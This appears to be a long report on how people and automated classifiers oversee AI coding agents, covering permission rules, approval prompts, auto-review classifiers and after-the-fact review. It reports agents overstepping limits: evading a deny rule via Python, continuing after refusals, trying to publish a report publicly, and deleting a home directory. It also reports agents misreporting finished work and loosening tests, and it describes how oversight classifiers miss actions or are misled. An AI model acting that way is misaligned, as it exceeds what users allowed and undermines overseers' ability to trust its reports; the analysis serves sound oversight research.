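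Before giving a final opinion, most reviewers had to identify an assumption behind one of the plan's steps, consider what would happen if a crucial step failed or changed, or do both. The rest just clicked "Proceed". Reviewers who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty plans than those who considered a failed step, although participants thought the question about failure was more helpful. Neither question made a reliable difference compared with clicking "Proceed".

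Even the difference between the two questions is doubtful. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences among people and tasks, the assumptions group was the least accurate. In the adjusted analysis, reviewers also did better on faulty plans than on sound ones, the opposite of the unadjusted comparison. So many reversals suggest a coding mistake in one of the analyses. A company would need better evidence before making its reviewers answer such questions.

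The reviewers in this experiment also had the finished draft, which contained the same error as the plan. Some may have found the error there, which someone who approves a plan before work begins cannot do, so catch rates for plan approval alone could well be lower. The published evidence has a gap. Anthropic's figure comes from a current agent but does not show which plans were faulty, while the experiments with known faults used older models and participants with little at stake.

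### Allow rules that admit almost anything

A plan covers one job, but an allow rule, which lets an agent take certain actions without asking, also covers jobs that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for some shell commands. These are typed instructions to the computer that can do anything from listing files to erasing a disk.

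Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic found that 5% of users allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. It does not specify whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are percentages of those who wrote a rule, about half of them did, or 24% of all active users.

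Permission to run "any Python command" lets an agent do anything that the developer's own user account can do, because Python is a general programming language. A short Python program can delete files, send data to another computer or start any other program. A developer may grant this permission thinking it only lets the agent run tests, and the mistake is hard to see because the rule contains only a familiar name.

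Adding a deny rule may not help. If a developer blocks the usual command for deleting files but allows Python, the agent can delete the same files with a line of Python. It may simply be working around an obstacle to finish the job, without intending to evade the rule. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, which would help here.

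A narrower rule could allow only one named script, such as a program that counts matching accounts. This works only if the sandbox or file permissions prevent the agent from changing the script. Otherwise, the agent may rewrite the file and then run it under the same permission.

People understandably write broad rules, because agents constantly write new commands. A rule that exactly matches today's command may not cover tomorrow's, so the agent has to ask again. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Wang and colleagues point out that such clicks widen an agent's permissions and that nothing later narrows them. A click made in a hurry may still apply months later. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

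Anthropic now suspends users' broadest permission rules in auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans in August 2026. In this mode an automated classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action, including commands that an "any Python command" rule would have allowed. The rules apply again if the user switches to another mode. Users set these rules themselves, but many probably did not realise how much they were allowing.

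Auto mode also has "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or passwords outside the company, and organisations can add their own. These rules describe effects, which are closer to what people care about than commands are. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A rule that allowed "uploading reports" would have allowed both attempts. The classifier blocked the second because of where the report was going.

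Rules that judge one action at a time also miss harms that build up over several permitted actions, because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes. For example, an agent that may read customer records and send email can leak the records to a supplier using only permitted actions. To prevent this in advance, the company has to write a rule about the combination or avoid giving one agent both permissions.

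### Rules that put the decision off

Yan tested whether people without a software background could set better boundaries if the rules were in plain language. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

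The group with rules blocked 40% of the unrequested actions, while the group that judged every action blocked 60%. Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the gap was similar among participants recruited earlier.

The main reason was that people rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left each decision to a later approval prompt, so those rules worked as per-instance checks. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person had approved 133 at such a prompt.

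The definite rules did better, blocking 31 of the 46 unrequested actions they covered, though 20 of those 31 were in a single category, private information. None of the day's tasks required the assistant to read private information, so "never" was the ideal rule for that category, but only 10 of the 35 people in the group chose it.

They couldn't have known that, because they had to set the rules before they saw what would happen that day. In the other categories, no definite rule would have worked well. "Never spend money" would have blocked the airport ride that the user had asked for, and "always allow spending" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Yan suggests narrower rules that depend on the amount, recipient or purpose. For example, a rule that allowed only payments for transport would have permitted the ride and blocked the lounge pass. People could write such a rule more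 easily after seeing a few typical cases, just as a manager could improve the definition of "unused" after looking at a sample of accounts.

Even a definite rule requires a way to sort actions into its categories. Yan also built a system that uses an AI model to do this, based on the names and descriptions of an agent's tools. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each type of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked. Yan concludes that the system is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

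The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues did not make up for loose early checks by checking individual actions more carefully, which would have made the loose checks matter less. Those who gave agents more autonomy in planning were also more likely to approve actions without close review. This held for all seven types of action in the survey, including destructive commands and access to passwords. These developers were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could reach.

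## Approving an AI agent's actions one by one

When no rule already allows or blocks an action, the agent's harness can pause until the user approves or rejects it. This check often fails because the user can't tell a bad action from a good one, or has stopped paying attention by the time a bad one comes up.

### What happens at a permission prompt

A coding agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that one session can repeat this loop hundreds of times. A permission prompt pauses the loop between the proposal and the action.

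The harness checks each action against its rules to determine whether to pause. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode lets the agent read files in the project without asking, but prompts the user for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor prompt less often and let the agent edit files in the project without asking.

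The approval prompt shows the proposed action and a few possible answers. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asked Codex to change the word "hello" to "replaced" in a file outside the project folder. Codex displayed a line of shell script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word and searched the file for both versions. The user could approve it and also tell Codex not to ask again about that editing command, which would create an allow rule. Claude Code sometimes offers an option to approve the command and let an automated reviewer handle later ones.

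If the user refuses, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals.

### Why a command hides its effects

The edit in the Codex example was tiny, but the user had to work that out from the script. A prompt normally shows the text of a command, but the same command can do very different things depending on the files around it. Zhong and colleagues give the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever setup.py contains.

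In the account example, the agent might ask to run a script called "delete_accounts.py" on a list called "matches.csv". The prompt shows only these two file names, and both look right. The approver would have to open the script to see which database it connects to, and the list to see whose accounts it will delete.

Even a short command that doesn't run code from another file can mislead an approver. One agent tried to delete a file named "~". In a shell, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead. An approver who knew the agent was clearing up a stray file could easily have approved it.

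Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks that someone had demonstrated or flaws that nobody had yet exploited. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was permanent. The researchers judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. (Some reports had both problems.)

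So the more common failure was that nobody reviewed the action at all. The researchers argue that people switch prompts off because they are frequent and uninformative. That is plausible, but the reports can't show how often prompts work, because someone who refuses a bad command has no damage to complain about and will rarely file a report.

A harness could prompt the user about a command's effect instead of the command itself. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that pauses when a program tries to read a sensitive file and shows the user a prompt that names the file. A user can decide whether a program should read a private key, even without understanding the command that led to the attempt.

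*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment on how much improving the approval prompt helps. Each of 80 volunteers saw one of four kinds of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wanted an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
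|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it around the consequence could be chance, since only 20 people saw each kind of prompt. Better prompts also took longer to read, so a user whose agent asks 100 times a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Even with the best prompt, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

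### How developers decide

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. The rise could mean that users pay less attention or that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands.

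Developers describe approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many similar requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 developers. One had worried about permissions at first, but stopped caring after noticing that the requests were all alike. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third described approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

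Salerno and colleagues then asked a larger group of 107 practitioners the same questions. Of these, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). About three-quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% looked harder at requests they hadn't expected. A third said they had become less careful over time.

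This way of rationing attention is reasonable, but it relies on the request looking dangerous or unexpected. The manager in the account example expects to delete a list of accounts, so the request with the wrong database address would look familiar, although the word "delete" might still prompt a second look.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often did this for at least one of seven types of action. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the code.

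Developers who knew about the risks didn't review actions more closely either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who delegate more also hear about more problems, in ways the adjustment missed. Awareness itself probably doesn't make people careless, but the result gives companies little reason to expect that circulating accounts of past incidents will improve approvals.

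### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published a much more direct test in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the experiment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

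The testers blocked 143 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated classifier in its auto mode, which blocked 937, or 89%. The testers and the classifier both blocked 137 commands, only the classifier blocked 800, and only the testers blocked six.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
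| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom row shows how people did alone, but the row above it is more relevant to using a person as a backstop for software. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, testers blocked six, or about 5%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. Testers would have blocked about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, so they seem to have struggled with the same commands as the classifier.

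A company that required both the human reviewer and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0%, so adding the human reviewer would have made almost no difference. A human reviewer alone would have stopped far fewer.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This looks like approval fatigue, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be the ones who reach the fiftieth, and Anthropic does not specify whether it placed the dangerous command at random.

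Fatigue within the session cannot account for most of the misses, because testers missed five out of six of the commands they should have blocked even when they were fresh. If they had kept blocking 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore help only a little, unless the testers had already picked up the habit of clicking "yes" in their daily work.

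### How far to trust the result

Anthropic ran this experiment to support a change to its own product. It used an outside vendor and published the counts, so others can check the arithmetic, but it chose the commands and the comparison itself. It does not say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, the classifier's 89% depends on a few judgements repeated many times.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and nothing they cared about was at risk. Salerno and colleagues found that people grant requests more readily in an isolated environment, and a tester who approved a destructive command may have assumed, correctly, that it couldn't hurt anyone. Developers who see the name of their own production database might approve fewer destructive commands.

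The testers also had not chosen the goal. Users know what they meant to ask for, which is their main advantage over software, and they often need that knowledge to tell a helpful deletion from a disastrous one. Paid testers on an assigned task have little of it, so the experiment gave them less chance to use this advantage, although recognizing a clearly dangerous command should require less of this knowledge than judging a borderline one.

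A reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test, and Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe ones. It does report that users reject 3% of all prompts in ordinary use. If nearly all of those prompts are safe, users wrongly refuse at most about 3% of the safe ones.

Two independent experiments measured how often reviewers approved actions they should have stopped and how often they refused actions they should have allowed. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, reviewers who saw a short description of the action stopped 45% of unsafe requests and wrongly refused 8%. In Yan's experiment, the group that judged every action stopped 60% of the unrequested actions and refused about 6% of those the task required.

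These catch rates are far higher than 13.6%, but half of the requests in the first experiment and seven out of 18 in the second were bad, and people find more of what they are looking for when it is common. Anthropic's test, with its single planted command, is closer to ordinary use in how rarely bad requests appear, but its environment is less realistic. The rate for real developers is probably somewhere between these results, and a company would be unwise to count on the upper end.

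Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, accepted that an automated reviewer is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the harmful commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to attacks, and preferred to find ways of running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Limiting access in this way is an upstream check that doesn't depend on anyone recognising a bad command.

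### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

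Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from people's own work. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not say how often each kind of session is flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. The flagged manual sessions would include 63 seriously harmful ones and the flagged auto mode sessions 72, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall despite its lower percentage. If the systems flag both kinds equally often, auto mode is much better.

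Users also chose their own mode. Someone about to change a production system might well have switched to manual approval for that reason, which would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group. Many people in that group had also written allow rules, so some harmful actions may never have triggered a prompt. The comparison is informative about manual approval as people use it, but much less so about what a careful reviewer could achieve.

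### How an automated reviewer decides

Auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. The harness first applies the user's rules, except for very broad allow rules. It then allows most read-only actions and edits to project files, since developers can usually reverse such edits. The classifier judges most of the remaining actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

As Anthropic originally described it, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Anything it blocks goes to a second stage, where the model reasons about the action before deciding. This cut the false alarms to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the two stages together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the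 first stage alone.

The sample of 52 is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. This estimate is still useful alongside the 11% from the experiment, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the real ones were often close to what the user had requested.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. The classifier also doesn't see tool outputs, such as file contents or database query results. This protects it from hostile text in those outputs, and Anthropic found that it did better without them.

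In the account example, this design would help with only one of the errors. The classifier can read a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, so it could detect the live database's address in what should be a rehearsal. A human approver who saw only the script's file name would miss it. But the misread date and the 3,000 customers who never log in are in the data the database returned. The classifier never receives that data, so it can't detect that the wrong people are on the list.

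The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Under Anthropic's current documentation, users must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so telling Claude that it may overwrite history isn't enough unless the user also names the branch.

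This pattern supports part of Wang and colleagues' case for keeping people involved. They argue that some requests are ambiguous because the user left out necessary information, which no model can recover. Only the user can settle whether "clean up" included the shared history. But the user doesn't have to approve every command, because an automated reviewer can handle the clear cases and ask about the ambiguous ones. Wang and colleagues also favour this arrangement. Their April 2026 survey of 21 products found none that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, but that finding is already out of date.

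### What comes back to the user

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. The user sees a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary approval prompts return. Users can also write "ask" rules, which always require their approval for chosen commands.

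Returning most blocked actions to the agent instead of the user makes sense because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic reported, the classifier would stop about eight of them and wrongly stop about 40 harmless ones. If all 48 went to a person, five out of six would be false alarms, and the person would soon learn to approve them. When the agent handles them, a false alarm usually means the agent has to make one more attempt.

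Even a very accurate filter may not make people more careful about the actions that reach them. In one of Yan's groups, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Participants still approved 46% of those seven, no better than the 40% in the group that judged all 18. Many of the actions looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, so more attention alone might not have changed the answers.

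### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. The main difference is that Codex works inside a sandbox and a second agent reviews only its requests to go outside it, as OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains. The reviewer considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effects.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have had to decide on all 720 requests.

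OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Anthropic reported 89%, but the two companies used different test cases, so the figures don't show which product is better. OpenAI measured false alarms by checking how often the reviewer accepted requests that users had already approved, and it accepted 99.1% of them. If some of those users had clicked "yes" without looking, a perfect reviewer should have disagreed with them more often.

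The sandbox lets OpenAI's approach skip review for most actions, but harmful actions inside the sandbox can then go unreviewed. In the account example, the reviewer would see the command to the live database but not one that overwrote the archive of old records inside the sandbox. Anthropic's classifier has a smaller gap of the same kind, because it examines more shell commands but skips most edits to project files. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security and that testers had misled it into approving commands.

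### When to review an action personally

Despite these results, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, explaining that auto mode relies on classifiers and so can't eliminate risk. In its earlier article, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already approves every action carefully.

Some customers follow this advice. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but manually checks each action that affects live systems. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer switches back to manual approval before Claude sends reviews of colleagues' code. A manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. All three reserve their attention for a few actions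 that are hard to undo, though Anthropic selected these success stories for its own website.

The advice can still be right even though people in Anthropic's experiment caught only 5% of what the classifier missed. The experiment did not test reviewers like the engineer at Gusto, who knows the systems, expects danger and has something to lose. These differences should affect how much a reviewer catches.

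According to Anthropic's documentation, the first rule that matches an action decides how it is handled, so a command that an "ask" rule sends to the user does not also go to the classifier. Switching to Manual mode replaces the classifier too. A user who takes over a decision therefore loses the classifier's judgement on it, and improves safety only by judging better than the classifier would. Someone who reads the command as quickly as the testers did would make the system less safe.

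Taking over a decision is worthwhile only if the user will really investigate it. The manager in the account example could leave the queries and the rehearsal to auto mode and write one "ask" rule for the script that deletes accounts from the live database. When the prompt appears, the manager could open the script, confirm the address, check that the archive exists and compare a sample of the accounts with their traffic records before answering. This might take an hour, but the prompt would appear only once.

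## Reviewing an AI agent's work after it is done

A manager who checks a script before an agent runs it has to predict what the script will do to the database. After the run, the manager can look at the database to see what the script did. The manager therefore has better information in a later review than at a permission prompt, but the review comes too late unless the company can undo the agent's work or has kept it from taking effect.

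### When the check can wait

Software companies often hold work back with pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program that stay separate from the main version until someone merges them. If the reviewer finds a mistake before the merge, no customer has used the faulty code.

Reviewing an agent's finished work helps only if a person does it before the change is merged into the main version. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular software projects. Agents were the only recorded reviewers of 7,625, people were the only recorded reviewers of 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. About one in six therefore had a recorded human review, although people may have looked at others without leaving a comment. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined pull requests that changed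 both a program and the infrastructure it runs on, where a mistake can do more damage. Between 43% and 56% of the agents' requests of this kind were merged without human inspection.

An agent's work can be hard to undo once it has taken effect. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, argue that exact restoration has three requirements. First, there must be a full record of the earlier state, so an archive that omits customers' settings is not enough. Second, whoever has to undo the action must be able to do so without another person's help, which rules out an archive that only a different department can load. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If a customer's software stops working and the customer signs up with a competitor, restoring the account does not bring the customer back.

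Restoring a backup can also do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with text files, restoring a saved copy erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Merging the old and new versions worked when the edits were in different paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a separate decision. If the agent deletes accounts on Monday and the company restores Monday's backup on Thursday, the company loses three days of orders from its other customers. To avoid this, it would have to restore only the missing accounts, which gets harder the longer the review waits.

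*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that reverting a file on one's own computer does not retract a published release, and concludes that actions that are harder to repair should get more evidence and independent review beforehand. Such actions may be common. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use on a five-level scale of how hard their actions are to reverse. They put 333 in the lowest level, for tools that only read, and 115 of the other 203 in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. These are draft ratings made with help from AI. When one of them reviewed a sample, also with help from AI, only 75 of 148 new ratings matched the old ones, and most of the others were higher.

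### Silent and visible defects

Even when there is time to fix a mistake, the reviewer has to notice it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's initial code, which was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, the code had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment that exposed the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement of the task but did not make the check fail. Participants could not hand in their work until it passed the check, and the researchers had told them that the check covered only basic functionality.

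One program was supposed to add up members' charges and subtract their refunds, but it silently ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would, because the program would return 50 instead of zero.

Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. For 34 (79%) of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a company would learn very little from asking reviewers how sure they are.

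The 39% catch rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of their silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Failing to check did not cause most of the misses. The researchers traced what participants did in each task with a silent defect. After the first three tasks, they also showed participants how their solutions had done.

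| What participants did | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the defect | 10 | 18 |

The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, although participants were no more likely to do extra checks. They seem to have chosen better checks and understood the results better, perhaps because they expected a trap or had some practice. Many of the extra checks in both rounds were too general to help, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code.

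Across both rounds, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, and recognised the defect in 30 of them. In the 36 cases without such evidence, they resolved only two defects. Better programmers are probably better at both designing a test and reading its result, so giving the same evidence to a weaker reviewer might help less. But the gap is so large that most of the difficulty must have been in getting the evidence.

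Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into fixing what they had found, so the difference doesn't show that longer reviews find more defects.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 (9%) when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those 11 cases came from six people, and two more catches would have tripled the rate. Participants also caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one. If failures reliably improved later reviews, we would expect a higher share afterward. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

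### What developers do with passing tests

One participant said of the check and some test cases that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Several professional developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also treated passing tests as proof that an agent's code was right. One said that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all. Another pointed out that spotting a bad test result is easier than going through the code.

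When a reviewer asks an agent to fix one fault, the agent may change other parts of the program too. The reviewer then has to read everything again, whereas repeating a test takes almost no effort. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, and half admitted they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

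But only 38% of those developers said they relied on automated tests when reviewing an agent's code, while 56% inspected the changes themselves. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) also found signs of caution when they surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Of those surveyed, 55% considered reasoning through critical cases themselves enough evidence to approve AI-written code, compared with 29% for human-written code. They gave test coverage less weight for AI-written code.

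These are people's descriptions of their own standards, which they may not meet when they are busy. Rahman and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject code changes. Labelling a change as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Reviewers who know that AI code needs more care may still check it less carefully when it is hard to read.

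### Reading the agent's record

A reviewer can also read a record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that lets users edit its plan, and it mostly looked for information on websites.

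In the first study, the record described every step, with summaries and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had failed to find the child price and had estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

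The researchers then tried three shorter displays, keeping the full record available. Participants identified 39% of the agent's wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so easier errors may explain some of the difference. The list also took the longest to check.

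People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and it often was. A flowchart of the aquarium task could show the agent looking up the ticket and pass prices and comparing the totals, as a careful person would, but it would not show that one of the prices was a guess. A list of assumptions could include "child's ticket price estimated", so the reviewer would know to look up that price.

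For the third study, the researchers recruited 12 new participants and built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the full record. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with this interface and 35 of 48 with the ordinary record. The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each, and that the scores differed only because they rejected two right answers when using the ordinary record.

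When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one.

The interface put a green tick next to each requirement that the agent reported meeting. The researchers added the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the reviewers' false confidence.

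### Evidence from outside the agent

An agent's account of its work can differ from what it did. In the first Magentic-UI study, a participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart on the website contained two. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull request descriptions sometimes listed changes that were not in the code. Only 1.7% of the pull requests had severe mismatches, but 41% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that agents often reported a job as complete when parts were missing or broken.

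The shopping cart was better evidence than the log because the website had produced it. In the account example, the database can keep its own record of deletions, and the agent should not be able to edit that record. It would show which database lost the accounts and when, even if the agent's summary described a successful rehearsal. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

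Tests need the same independence. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* warns that if a pull request changes both the program and its automatic checks, passing those checks gives no independent assurance. An agent may have loosened a test because the test was outdated or because the agent's code could not pass it. The test passes in either case, so someone has to review the change to the test separately.

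Reviewing a test is not easy either. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 programmers on AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state a condition a program's result must meet. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and were about equally confident in both cases. Adding a written explanation did not help overall, and incomplete explanations led to worse judgements than exact ones.

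One function in the experiment returned the numbers that two lists had in common, each listed once. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right result is a single 1, but the faulty assertion required two 1s. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion realised it was wrong, though working through those two lists would have exposed the fault. In a follow-up with ten programmers who thought aloud, those who judged an assertion wrong had usually worked through an example that broke it.

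A stated condition is therefore most useful when someone tests it on a case with a known answer. The manager in the account example could require that no deleted account had sent a request in the previous 90 days, then test this condition on one customer known to use the automated interface. If the condition flags that customer, a program can apply it to all 40,000 accounts, though the manager would still have to think of automated traffic in the first place.

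After the deletion, the customers' software keeps sending requests with keys that no longer work, and the company's servers record a sudden rise in errors. This evidence can appear even if the people who wrote the rule never considered those customers, which gives a late review an advantage in finding a category error. But some harms don't show up this way. If the company had a legal duty to keep the records, for example, deleting them would cause no server errors.

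If the agent disables accounts instead of deleting them, the company can get much of this evidence before doing permanent damage. After the agent disabled a first batch of 500, the busiest automated customers would produce errors within minutes. The manager could then switch the accounts back on, apologise for a short interruption and correct the rule, with all the records intact.

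## Whether the person who set the goal answers for what the agent does

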